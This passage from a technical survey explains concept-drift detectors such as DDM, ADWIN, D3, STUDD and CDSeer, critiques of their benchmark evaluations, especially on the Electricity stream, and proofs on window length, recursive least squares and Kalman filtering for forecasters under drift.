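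João Gama and three co-authors proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004 for models whose predictions are either right or wrong. If the error rate after $i$ cases is $p_i$, its standard deviation is $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. DDM records $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ when $p_i + s_i$ is lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and an alarm when it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

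With an error rate of 0.10 after 1,000 cases, $s$ is about 0.0095, so the warning level is 0.119 and the alarm level is 0.1285. If the error rate then rises to 0.12, it never triggers the alarm, however long it stays there. If it jumps to 0.20 instead, the alarm comes after about 240 more cases.

A long stable record slows DDM because $p_i$ averages over every case since the start, so old cases dilute new errors. After 10,000 cases at an error rate of 0.10, the alarm level is lower, at 0.109, but the same jump takes about 640 cases to detect. A later variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, counters this by discarding old cases, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026) explain in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*.

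Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, spares the user from guessing how fast the stream will change. It keeps a window of $n$ recent errors, each between 0 and 1. After each new error it considers the ways to cut the window into an older part with $n_0$ errors and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by too much, it drops the oldest errors and tests again. The cut rule is

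$$|\hat{\mu}_0 - \hat{\mu}_1| > \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

where $\delta$ is a false-alarm level that the user picks. With 800 older errors, 200 newer ones and $\delta = 0.002$, $m$ is 160 and the averages must differ by more than 0.21.

If the average has not changed within the window, the rule guarantees that the chance of ADWIN dropping anything at a given step is at most $\delta$. This bound applies to each step, so it is weaker than the guarantee of the WATCH method in the previous section, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. At $\delta = 0.002$, a year of hourly steps could produce up to 17 false alarms without breaking the guarantee, though the bound is loose and the actual number should be much lower.

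The two methods respond differently to a long history. The table gives the approximate wait for an alarm when the error rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.20, ignoring random variation.

| Stable cases before the jump | DDM | ADWIN, $\delta = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 cases | 4,200 cases |
| 10,000 | 640 cases | 920 cases |

ADWIN is slow to detect a change after a short history because its threshold must be valid for every possible cut of the window. It detects changes faster later on because a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the old average. Software versions usually shorten these delays by using a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.

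Storing the whole window would take too much memory on an endless stream, so Bifet and Gavaldà also give a compressed version, ADWIN2. It groups errors into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stores only the sum of each block. When it has too many blocks of one size, it merges the two oldest into a block of the next size, so memory grows with the logarithm of the window length. With up to five blocks of each size, a million errors fit into about 90 blocks. These sums contain no raw inputs, so an operator can keep them after deleting the data.

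Error rates can also be an unreliable sign of drift when the model keeps learning. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives an example in which the true boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed while a model updates after every case. The error rate falls throughout because the model is still catching up with the boundary. A detector that signals drift only when errors rise would raise no alarm, even though the boundary keeps moving.

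### Detectors that need few outcomes or none

Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that labelling 0.5% of daily tweets for hate speech would cost $50,000 a day and require 350 people. Forecasters get outcomes for free but late, so the advantage of a label-free detector in forecasting is speed. As the previous section proved, no such detector can find a change in the mapping from inputs to outcomes if the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

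The simplest change detectors compare two windows of data with a statistical test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the windows' cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each possible cut-off. For two windows of 500 values and a 0.1% significance level, the test signals a change when the gap exceeds about 0.12. It can run on each input separately or on the model's predictions. The older window can stay fixed at the training data or slide along behind the newer one. A sliding window may miss a slow change because both windows move together, while a fixed one will keep triggering alarms when the season changes.

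The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) checks many inputs for drift at once by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, much like the classifier that supplies weights for covariate shift. It measures how well the classifier separates the two groups by the AUC, the chance that a random new case gets a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC above a chosen threshold triggers the alarm. Khan and Sadaoui note that D3 finds only linear drift patterns. For example, a linear classifier cannot separate old cases from new ones if an input's average stays the same while its spread doubles.

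Neither approach takes the model into account. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate the problem with two classifiers that learned from different features of the same data. The same shift ruins one classifier's accuracy and leaves the other's unchanged, but a test on the inputs gives the same result for both. Their own method, margin density, tracks the share of cases in the region where the classifier is uncertain and raises an alarm when that share changes. On six data sets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, it gave far fewer false alarms than detectors that watched the features, and it performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels.

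Margin density tracks changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ only when the inputs near the class boundary also change. This may be common in cybersecurity, where attackers change their behaviour to get past the classifier. A forecaster has no class boundary, but the share of forecasts with unusually wide prediction intervals might serve the same purpose.

*STUDD* (2021), by Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, detects change from disagreement between two models. The deployed model is the teacher, and a second model, the student, is trained to reproduce its predictions on the training data. Both then predict every new case, and a Page-Hinkley test runs on their disagreements. The two models should disagree more often when inputs move into regions where the student learned little. The method carries over easily to forecasters because the test can run directly on the numerical gap between two forecasts. However,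 it also monitors inputs rather than forecast errors.

A small number of outcomes gets around the limit. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, present CDSeer, a detector developed with the telecoms company Ericsson. It works as follows:

1. The deployed model and a second model, the inspector, both classify each new case. A Page-Hinkley test runs on their disagreements.
2. For each window of 1,000 cases, CDSeer groups similar cases into clusters and asks an expert to label one case per cluster, at most 1% of the window.
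3. An algorithm spreads those labels to similar cases nearby, and CDSeer retrains the inspector on the result.

If the mapping changes, the inspector learns the new one from the expert's labels, and its predictions start to differ from the deployed model's. The method's weak point is its assumption that similar cases have the same label, since a new type of fraud might affect only some of the transactions in a cluster.

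### Why forecast errors are harder to monitor

Most of these methods come from work on classifiers, whose errors are either 0 or 1. A forecast error can be any size, so DDM needs a cut-off to label each forecast right or wrong, which discards the size of the error. ADWIN needs an upper limit on the error, and the operator has to clip anything above it. A limit high enough to fit one extreme storm would squeeze ordinary errors into a small part of the scaled range from 0 to 1, and ADWIN would take much longer to detect a change in them.

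Forecast errors also vary with the time of day and the calendar. A demand forecaster might have an error of 1.5 for 13 daytime hours and about 0.4 for the other 11, averaging 1.0 over the day. With the Page-Hinkley settings above, the total climbs by 5.2 during the daytime hours, and the alarm goes off every day although nothing has changed. Comparing each error with the usual error for that hour solves this. But if the operator runs a separate test for each hour, each test gets only one error a day, so a change that would have taken 13 hours to detect takes 13 days.

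Correlation between the errors of overlapping forecasts is harder to handle. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.8 and decays geometrically with distance. The average of 900 such errors is then only as precise as the average of 100 independent ones. A test that assumes independence underestimates the standard error by a factor of three, so its nominal 1% false-alarm rate becomes about 39%.

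Even a test with the correct error rate gives many false alarms if it runs often enough. A daily test at the 1% level produces about 3.7 false alarms per series per year, so a retailer with 10,000 product series would get about 100 a day. To reduce the rate to one false alarm per series every ten years, the operator must lower the level to about 0.03%. This raises the threshold for a normally distributed statistic from 2.6 to 3.6 standard errors, and the operator then needs about twice as much data to detect the same change.

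### Streams with a known change point

In a simulation the researcher decides when the change happens, and so can measure delays and count misses and false alarms. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022), Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues did this with three artificial streams. In the SEA stream, the class depends on whether two numbers add up to more than a threshold. The other two streams consist of made-up loan applications. The researchers trained classifiers on the first part of each stream and ran the detectors on the rest in batches, the first two without drift. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

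When the change was abrupt, ADWIN found it in the correct batch every time and gave no false alarms, whichever classifier supplied the errors. DDM and a variant designed for gradual drift missed the change in all ten runs on all three streams. On SEA, the error rate may have risen too little to reach DDM's alarm level because the old and new rules differ only in the threshold.

Detectors that compared distributions did worse than ADWIN. On SEA, the better ones detected the change without delay but raised false alarms in 10% to 20% of the drift-free batches. On the loan streams, where the researchers had turned categories into columns of zeros and ones, many of these detectors missed the change in most runs.

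ADWIN raised no false alarms in 20 drift-free batches per stream, two for each seed. This is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

When the drift was slow, with a transition of 10,000 cases or more, the false-alarm rate of the error-based detectors rose as high as 1.0, meaning an alarm in every drift-free batch. The rate for distribution-based detectors stayed roughly the same. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubt that error-based detectors are usable in practice, since nobody knows in advance how fast a real drift will be. That may be too harsh, because some of the false alarms may have been early detections. The software that generated the streams mixes old and new cases along an S-shaped curve, so with a transition of 20,000 cases, some new ones may already have appeared in batches that counted as drift-free.

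Detection also suffered when one class was twice as common as the other. ADWIN still gave no false alarms, but it detected the change only after about 80% of the test batches. The distribution-based detectors missed the change in many runs, often more than half.

Khan and Sadaoui (2026) compared 11 detectors and 4 ensembles, which combine many models and keep adjusting them. Their six simulated streams each had three changes at known positions, but they report only the AUC of a classifier retrained after each alarm, not detection delays, missed changes or false alarms. On abrupt changes, each detector's average AUC was between 0.58 and 0.69 with a decision tree as the classifier, and between 0.55 and 0.58 with a simpler one. The best ensemble, an adaptive random forest, reached 0.94.

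The ensemble's score shows that a model could learn these streams well, so the low scores probably have more to do with the retraining than with the detectors. Khan and Sadaoui used a window of 50 cases in all experiments, and even a detector that found every change immediately would score badly if its classifier had to start again from so few cases. The study is therefore good evidence that ensembles adapt better than a single model that restarts after each alarm, but weak evidence about which detector to use.

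Pham and colleagues compared CDSeer with a Page-Hinkley test that was given every label and with ECHO, an earlier method that requests labels when its model's confidence is low. They used three streams with known changes. By their account, the inputs did not change, so a label-free detector would have had no change to detect. Two streams were simulated, and the third was a month of network data from Ericsson's routers, where equipment upgrades had twice changed the relation between traffic measurements and congestion. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of changes found.

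| Stream | Page-Hinkley, all labels | ECHO | CDSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | Precision 100%, recall 50% | 14%, 100%, using 48% of labels | 71%, 100%, using 0.6% of labels |
| SEA | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50%, using 100% | 62%, 80%, using 0.6% |
| Sine (simulated) | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50%, using 0.03% | 48%, 80%, using 0.6% |

Each stream contains only two changes, so a recall of 50% means the detector missed one. On the router data, CDSeer made 80 label requests in a month and ECHO made 22,459. But CDSeer's precision on SEA ranged from 42% to 80% and its recall from 50% to 90%, depending on the window and the number of stored labels. The best combination differed from stream to stream, and an operator whose stream has no known changes can't measure precision and recall to find it.

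Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the router data. The model was right 96.6% of the time without a detector and 96.8% of the time with CDSeer. Congestion occurred in fewer than 4.1% of cases, so a model that never predicted it would have been right about 96% of the time.

### Streams without a known change point

Recorded streams are more realistic than simulated ones, but usually nobody knows when they changed. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, reviewed ten label-free detectors and tested seven of them on eleven recorded streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended on chance. They recommend D3, the Image-Based Drift Detector or Semi-Parametric Log-Likelihood, depending on which measure matters most to the user.

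They also found problems with two common measures of success. The mean time ratio divides the average time between false alarms by the average detection delay, then multiplies the result by the share of changes found. None of these quantities can be calculated without known change points. Lift-per-drift is the gain in accuracy over a model that never adapts, divided by the number of alarms. A detector that gains 5 points with one alarm scores higher than one that gains 20 points with ten alarms, though most operators would prefer the second.

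One way researchers have tried to make up for the missing change points is to use a known event. The best-known recorded stream, Electricity, contains half-hourly data from the New South Wales electricity market between May 1996 and December 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. On 2 May 1997 a reform allowed wholesale trade with neighbouring regions, and three input columns that had been constant began to vary. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues treated the reform as the true change and checked which detectors raised an alarm that week and not before.

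ADWIN did so with every classifier, and DDM did so with three of the five. Of 16 distribution-based variants, one was exactly right, one raised no alarm, and the other 14 raised an alarm in every drift-free week. The reform came only about two weeks after the training data ended, so the false-alarm rates again rest on very few batches. The reform was a change in the inputs, but nobody has established whether the mapping from inputs to price changed on the same day.

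Their other recorded stream was flight delays, with the weekend as the change. Nearly every detector that found the change also raised false alarms on both earlier weekdays. Weekends recur every seven days, so a forecaster that takes the day of the week as an input would not need an alarm for them.

Studies can also use a second detector's alarms in place of known changes. On Electricity, rainfall records and data on failed computing jobs at Google, Pham and colleagues ran a Page-Hinkley test on a model that they never retrained and counted its alarms as the real changes. It found 22 in Electricity. When they ran the same test with retraining after each alarm, its precision against those 22 was only 58% and its recall 64%. CDSeer had a precision of 30% and a recall of 73%. These percentages measure agreement with the Page-Hinkley test on the model without retraining, rather than with known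 changes.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues put the number of changes in the Electricity stream at 1, Pham and colleagues put it at 22, and Khan and Sadaoui treat it as unknown. *AIBL* (2026), which presents a method that learns from stored examples, does not measure recovery after a change on this stream because the data has no drift markers.

Most studies avoid the question by measuring how accurate the model is when it retrains after each alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues did this on 19 benchmark streams and also counted the labels each method used. The table gives each method's average rank across the streams, where 1 is best.

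| When the model retrains | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.82 | 2.13 |
| Student and teacher disagree more | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Predictions change, sliding comparison | 6.58 | 4.34 |
| Predictions change, fixed comparison | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| Any input changes | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| Errors rise, outcomes arrive late | 4.50 | 5.21 |
| Errors rise, outcomes arrive at once | 4.34 | 6.24 |
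| On a fixed schedule | 4.16 | 9.24 |

Among the label-free methods, the more accurate ones used more labels. The test on individual inputs was the most accurate, but on 13 of the 19 streams it triggered so many alarms that it used more than 90% of the labels, which makes it hard to tell from retraining on a schedule. Following the errors did better, coming close to the accuracy of the fixed schedule with far fewer labels. Delaying the outcomes by 250 or 500 cases made little difference to it, which is encouraging for forecasters. How much an extra update is worth depends on its cost, which the comparisons of retraining schedules below address.

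The student-teacher method failed on a stream of hourly bike rentals, where the task was to predict whether demand would be high or low. It raised no alarms and scored 0.02 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. Retraining on a schedule scored 0.33. A likely explanation is that the bike scheme became more popular, so the same weather went with more rentals in the second year than in the first. That would have changed the mapping from weather to demand, but the student's predictions would still have matched the teacher's, so the method would not have detected the change.

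### The electricity-price benchmark

Accuracy after retraining is a flawed measure, as a test on the Electricity stream showed. In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) tried a rule that ignores all the inputs and repeats the last label, so if the price just went up, it predicts up again. The price falls in 58% of cases, so the rule would be right $0.58^2 + 0.42^2 \approx 51\%$ of the time if the labels were independent, but it was right 85.3% of the time.

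The rule works because the labels come in long runs. "Up" means the price is above its average over the past 24 hours, and a price above that average usually stays there for several half-hours. Žliobaitė ran ten adaptive classifiers on the stream, and only two beat the rule, with accuracies of 88.6% and 86.7%. Of 17 results she collected from published papers, 11 were below the rule's 85.3%.

She then showed that a worthless detector can look good on such data. The detector raises an alarm with probability $\rho$ at each step, whether or not the data have changed, and each alarm restarts a classifier that predicts the most common label since its last restart. With no alarms, the classifier predicts "down" every time and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm at every step, it repeats the previous label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with $\rho$.

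Other papers report similar results. *CD-MOA* (2013), which describes software for testing detectors, cites earlier work in which accuracy on Electricity rose when a detector gave many false alarms. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) shows that a "non-change detector" can improve a classifier's accuracy and attributes this to the dependence between successive observations. It advises against judging detectors by classifier performance alone.

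*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012) reported that adding a detector significantly improved two classifiers on Electricity, but left open whether the detector had found abrupt changes or the build-up of gradual drift. Žliobaitė's experiment suggests that the restarts may instead have helped by making the classifiers rely on recent labels. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) tracked the error rate of an adaptive model on the same stream and found that it settled near 0.146, without the abrupt changes that the DDM paper had found in 2004. The 2025 paper attributes this to the model's ability to adapt, but repeating the last label gives almost the same error rate, 0.147.

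The methods in the studies above also do worse on Electricity than repeating the last label. Pham and colleagues report an accuracy of 66% without a detector, 74% with the fully labelled Page-Hinkley test and 77% with CDSeer, all well below the 85.3% from repeating the last label. In the experiments of Cerqueira and colleagues, no method scored above 0.52 on Cohen's kappa for this stream, while repeating the last label would score about 0.70. The comparison is unfair to detectors that work without labels, because they have no last label to repeat, but it is fair to the methods that received every label immediately, the better of which scored 0.49.

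Forecasters already receive their latest outcomes through the lookback window, so a restart gives them less of this hidden benefit. Test results can still mislead, though, because demand at a given hour yesterday is a good forecast of demand at that hour today. A test of a detector for forecasting therefore needs two baselines. The first is a rule that repeats the last value or the last seasonal value, as Žliobaitė recommends for classifiers. The second is the same forecaster updated equally often but at random times. If random updates help as much as the detector's, the gain comes from updating rather than from detecting change.

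## How much of the past a forecaster needs: proofs

After an alarm, an operator usually discards old data and refits the model to newer data. For simple streams, a few lines of algebra determine how much of the past to keep, and some forecasters need no stored observations.

### The best window

Suppose each observation is a mean plus noise, $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$. The noise is independent from step to step and has variance $s^2$, and the mean rises by $D$ at every step. A forecaster without any of this information estimates the current mean by averaging the last $w$ observations.

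The noise contributes a squared error of $s^2/w$. The drift contributes a lag, because the average observation in the window is about $w/2$ steps old and the mean has risen by about $Dw/2$ since then. Squaring the lag and adding the two parts gives

$$E(w) \approx \frac{s^2}{w} + \frac{D^2 w^2}{4}$$

The derivative is $-s^2/w^2 + D^2 w/2$, which equals zero when $w^3 = 2s^2/D^2$. With $s = 1$ and $D = 0.01$, the best window is about 27.

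| Window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.0 |

Modest mistakes about $D$ increase the error only a little. Guessing twice the true value gives a window of 17 and an error of 0.066, and guessing half gives a window of 43 and an error of 0.070. These errors are roughly a fifth to a quarter above the minimum. Tenfold mistakes increase the error much more, especially underestimates. A tenfold underestimate, 0.001, gives a window of 126 and an error of 0.40, while a tenfold overestimate, 0.1, gives a window of 6 and an error of 0.17.

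Real streams violate these assumptions, which changes the best window length. If neighbouring noise values have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example of overlapping forecasts, the noise variance is effectively nine times larger, and the best window grows to about 56.

A forecast horizon, by contrast, shortens the best window. When the forecaster predicts the mean $H$ steps ahead, its estimate lags by $w/2 + H$ steps instead of $w/2$. For $H = 24$, the best window falls to about 17 and the error triples to 0.16. The drift over those 24 steps would cause an error of 0.058 even if the forecaster knew the current mean exactly.

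The best window also depends on whether the drift keeps the same direction. Suppose the mean still moves by 0.01 per step but goes up or down at random. The moves partly cancel, so the error from lag is only about $D^2 w/3$. The best window is then $\sqrt{3}\,s/D \approx 173$, with an error of about 0.012. An operator who measured only the size of each step and chose a window of 27 would have about three times that error.

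### When the rate of change is unknown

Operators rarely know $D$, and few streams drift at a constant rate. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) allows almost any pattern of change. At each step a decision-maker picks a value, such as a forecast, and incurs a loss that depends on it. The loss function can change at every step, limited only by a budget $V$ on the sum of those changes. Regret is the decision-maker's total loss minus that of an oracle that knows every loss function in advance and always picks the best value.

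Much of the earlier theory compared forecasters with an easier benchmark, the best single value in hindsight. If the mean is 0 for the first half of a stream and 1 for the second, the best single forecast is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the mean at every step. Over $n$ steps, a forecaster that matches this benchmark has $n/4$ more total squared error than the oracle.

Besbes and colleagues prove that the average regret per step can shrink to zero if $V$ grows more slowly than $n$, but not if $V$ grows in proportion to $n$. In the steady drift above, $V$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the error stays at 0.055 however long the stream runs. For losses such as squared error, the lowest total regret that any method can guarantee grows as $\sqrt{Vn}$, compared with $\log n$ when nothing changes.

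Online gradient descent, restarted every $\sqrt{n \log n / V}$ steps, comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate. It moves the forecast a little towards each new outcome. Like a longer window, a longer interval between restarts averages out more noise but follows change less closely.

However, the operator needs to know $V$ in advance to set the interval. Besbes and colleagues calculate how much a wrong guess increases the regret bound in a harder setting, where the decision-maker learns only the loss for the value it picked. If the operator assumes that $V$ is constant when it grows as $n^{1/4}$, the bound grows as $n^{11/12}$ instead of $n^{3/4}$. At 10,000 steps, leaving out constants, the bound is about 4,600 instead of 1,000. Besbes and colleagues left the case of an unknown $V$ as an open problem, which *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*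 (2022) solved for that setting.

Forecasters have it easier, because they can score any possible forecast once they see the outcome. Baby and Wang (2019), in *Online Forecasting of Total-Variation-bounded Sequences*, study a single noisy series whose mean moves a total distance $C$, unknown to the forecaster. Their method, ARROWS, predicts the average of all observations since its last restart. At each step it estimates from those observations how far the mean has moved, and it restarts when the estimate crosses a threshold. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the jumps, its total squared error grows as $n^{1/3} C^{2/3} s^{4/3}$, the best possible rate.

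For a steady drift, $C = Dn$, so the error per step grows as $D^{2/3} s^{4/3}$. The best fixed window matches this rate, with an error of about $1.19\,D^{2/3} s^{4/3}$. But Baby and Wang also prove that moving averages and restarts on a fixed schedule have a total error of at least order $\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the mean jumps by 1 once in 10,000 steps. A short averaging window wastes data during the long stable stretches, and a long one is slow to recover after the jump. The best window is 173 steps long and gives a total squared error of about 115. A forecaster that restarts its average exactly at the jump has a total of about 18. If it takes 20 steps to detect the jump, its error rises by about 20.

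Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose the window from the data for whole classes of models, including linear regression. Earlier methods needed an upper limit $\Delta$ on the change per step and set the window in proportion to $\Delta^{-2/3}$, which is the cube-root rule again. An operator cannot estimate the drift directly, because each moment's distribution supplies only one observation. Their algorithm avoids the problem as follows:

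1. Start with the newest observation, so that $r = 1$.
2. Compare the newest $r$ observations with the newest $2r$. For every model in the class, the average loss on the two sets may differ, and the algorithm finds the largest such difference.
3. If that difference is at most four times an allowance for noise, double $r$ and repeat. Otherwise stop and fit the model to the newest $r$ observations.

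The algorithm grows its window, whereas ADWIN starts with a long window and cuts it. With high probability, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the error bound for the best window, even though the algorithm never estimates the drift. The constant can matter in practice. In the example with $D = 0.01$, with the allowance for noise set at $s/\sqrt{r}$, the algorithm would usually stop at $r = 128$, where the squared error is 0.42, more than seven times the minimum. An operator would therefore want to tune the factor of four.

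The method works well when drift goes back and forth. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, the mapping changes by $\Delta$ at every step, but no past mapping is more than $\Delta$ from the current one. Methods that rely on the size of each step use a short window, while theirs can use the whole record. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) replaces the worst-case allowance for noise with one calculated from the data, but only for discrete variables.

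### Assumptions behind guarantees for forecasters

Theorists have also tried to prove that particular online forecasting designs work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that hidden variables drive every change in the mapping, as rooftop solar did in the grid example. They prove that giving a forecaster the true hidden variables never raises the lowest achievable MSE, and that more accurate estimates of those variables help more.

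They also prove that the joint distribution of four consecutive observations is enough to recover the hidden variables, up to a change of units or labels. The proof requires that the probability densities are bounded and continuous, that different histories lead to different distributions of outcomes, and that any two values of the hidden variables differ visibly in how they affect the step from one observation to the next.

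The theorem assumes that the joint distribution is known, but an operator has to estimate it from a stream that keeps changing. One of the four observations also comes after the moment of the forecast, so it is unavailable in live use. If the hidden variables are estimated from the lookback window alone, the estimate adds no information to the window and cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. Any gain must then come from making the relation easier to learn, which experiments have to test.

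*Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) extends the rates of Baby and Wang to neural networks trained with flow matching, a method for generating samples from a distribution. It measures change differently than they do. Like the other results, it describes how fast the error grows but not how large it will be on a given stream.

| Work | What the operator must know | Main assumptions about the stream |
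|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | The budget $V$ | Convex losses; unbiased feedback at every step |
| Baby and Wang | The number of steps and the noise level | One series without other inputs; independent noise; forecasts one step ahead |
| Mazzetto and Upfal | A bound on the noise for the model class | Independent observations; for regression, inputs and outcomes within fixed limits |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | The joint distribution of four consecutive observations | Hidden variables cause all the change and have visible effects |

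Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy in forecasting, because consecutive lookback windows and outcomes overlap.

### Linear forecasters without old data

A window of observations still has to be stored, but a linear forecaster can do without one. It predicts $y$ from a list of inputs $x$ as $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is a list of coefficients. Instead of cutting off the past at a fixed age, it can discount each observation by a forgetting factor $k$ between 0 and 1 for every step since it arrived. The total loss at time $t$ is then

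$$\sum_{i \le t} k^{t-i}\,(y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2 = \theta^\top S\,\theta - 2\,\theta^\top b + \text{constant}$$

$$S = \sum_{i \le t} k^{t-i} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad b = \sum_{i \le t} k^{t-i} y_i x_i$$

The loss depends on the data only through $S$, $b$ and a constant that does not affect the best $\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $S\theta = b$. When a new pair arrives, the operator updates the two sums:

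$$S \leftarrow kS + x x^\top, \qquad b \leftarrow kb + yx$$

Multiplying the old sums by $k$ ages every earlier term by one step, so the new sums equal those computed from the whole record. This method is called recursive least squares.

Take one input and $k = 0.9$, and let $y$ be twice $x$ for two steps and then three times $x$.

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | $S$ | $b$ | $\theta = b/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
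| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 × 1 + 4 = 4.9 | 0.9 × 2 + 8 = 9.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.9 × 4.9 + 4 = 8.41 | 0.9 × 9.8 + 12 = 20.82 | 2.48 |

Weighting the three raw pairs by 0.81, 0.9 and 1 gives the same sums, 0.81 + 3.6 + 4 = 8.41 and 1.62 + 7.2 + 12 = 20.82. The coefficient would have been 2.64 with a forgetting factor of 0.5 and 2.44 with no forgetting.

With many inputs, solving $S\theta = b$ from scratch at every step is slow. *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (Zhang, 2022) derives the usual shortcut, which updates the inverse $P = S^{-1}$ and then adds $P x\,(y - \theta^\top x)$ to the coefficients. In step 3 this correction is $2 \times 2 / 8.41 = 0.48$, as in the table. Zhang also points out that without forgetting, $P$ keeps shrinking and the coefficients eventually stop responding to new data.

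The stored summary has a fixed size and lets the operator delete the raw data, but it can be large. An hourly forecaster with a 168-hour lookback window and a 24-hour horizon needs 14,196 distinct numbers for $S$ and 4,032 for $b$, which together equal more than two years of raw hourly values. The summary is also not anonymous, because anyone who sees $S$ before and after an update and knows $k$ can subtract one from the other to get $x x^\top$, which reveals the new input except for its sign.

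Replacing a window with discounting need not reduce accuracy either. For the steadily drifting mean, a forgetting factor with $1 - k = 2/w$ has approximately the same error as a window of $w$ steps. The best window is 27 steps, so $k = 0.926$ gives the same error of about 0.055.

Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020) report in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* that users choose $k$ by trial and error, usually between 0.99 and 0.9999, and that results can be extremely sensitive to it. The weights add up to about $1/(1-k)$ observations, so for hourly data the usual range corresponds to a memory of four days to over a year.

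Forgetting goes wrong when an input stops varying. Suppose one input is a holiday flag, $k$ is 0.99, and 1,000 hours pass without a holiday. The flag's part of $S$ shrinks by a factor of about 23,000. The holiday coefficient may hardly change, but almost no evidence supports it any longer, so the first hour of the next holiday largely overwrites it. Goel and colleagues propose forgetting only in the directions in which new information arrives, which would keep the holiday evidence intact until the next holiday.

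### Exponential smoothing and the Kalman filter

If the only input is the constant 1, recursive least squares estimates a level $m$. After a long run the update becomes

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1 - k)(y_t - m_{t-1})$$

This is simple exponential smoothing, and it stores a single number. With $k = 0.9$, a level of 100 and a new value of 110, the next forecast is 101.

In 1960 the economist John Muth worked out when this forecast is the best possible. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* rederives his result with modern tools, showing that the forecast is best when the series is a random walk plus independent noise, like the stream above whose mean moves up or down at random. Bernardi, Lanconelli and Lauria (2024) note that Muth gave two models with this property and that later statisticians defined others.

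The Kalman filter solves the same problem and also keeps track of its own uncertainty. Let the mean move at random with variance $q$ per step, and let $p$ be the variance of the filter's current estimate. Each step goes as follows:

1. Add $q$ to $p$, because the mean may have moved.
2. Compute the gain $K = p/(p + s^2)$, which is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the new observation.
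3. Move the estimate by $K$ times the forecast error.
4. Multiply $p$ by $1 - K$, because the observation has reduced the uncertainty.

With $s = 1$ and random steps of 0.01, $q$ is 0.0001 and the gain settles at about 0.01. From then on the filter is exponential smoothing with $k = 0.99$. Its squared error is about 0.010, compared with 0.012 for the best fixed window.

The filter can also track regression coefficients. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms*, show that recursive least squares with a forgetting factor $k$ is the same as a Kalman filter that adds $(1/k - 1)P$ to its uncertainty $P$ at each step. When $k = 0.99$, the uncertainty compounds at about 1% per step, which explains the trouble with the holiday coefficient. A filter with a fixed $q$ adds the same amount each time, and the operator can choose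 a larger $q$ for coefficients that change quickly. That is one reason to use the filter on electricity demand, as some forecasters did in 2020.

A constant $k$ or $q$ works poorly under sudden drift. Lai and Bernstein tested a filter that lowers its forgetting factor when recent errors exceed their long-run level. They simulated a weight on a spring that sometimes hit a wall missing from the filter's model. The factor dropped briefly after each of four collisions, and the estimates recovered faster than those of an ordinary Kalman filter. The test covered only one simulated system, but lowering the factor when errors rise is the same mechanism as a detector that triggers a partial restart.

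### Why neural networks have no exact summary

Recursive least squares works because the squared error of a linear model is a quadratic function of its coefficients. The sum of these errors is also quadratic, so a fixed number of values describes it, however many examples it includes.

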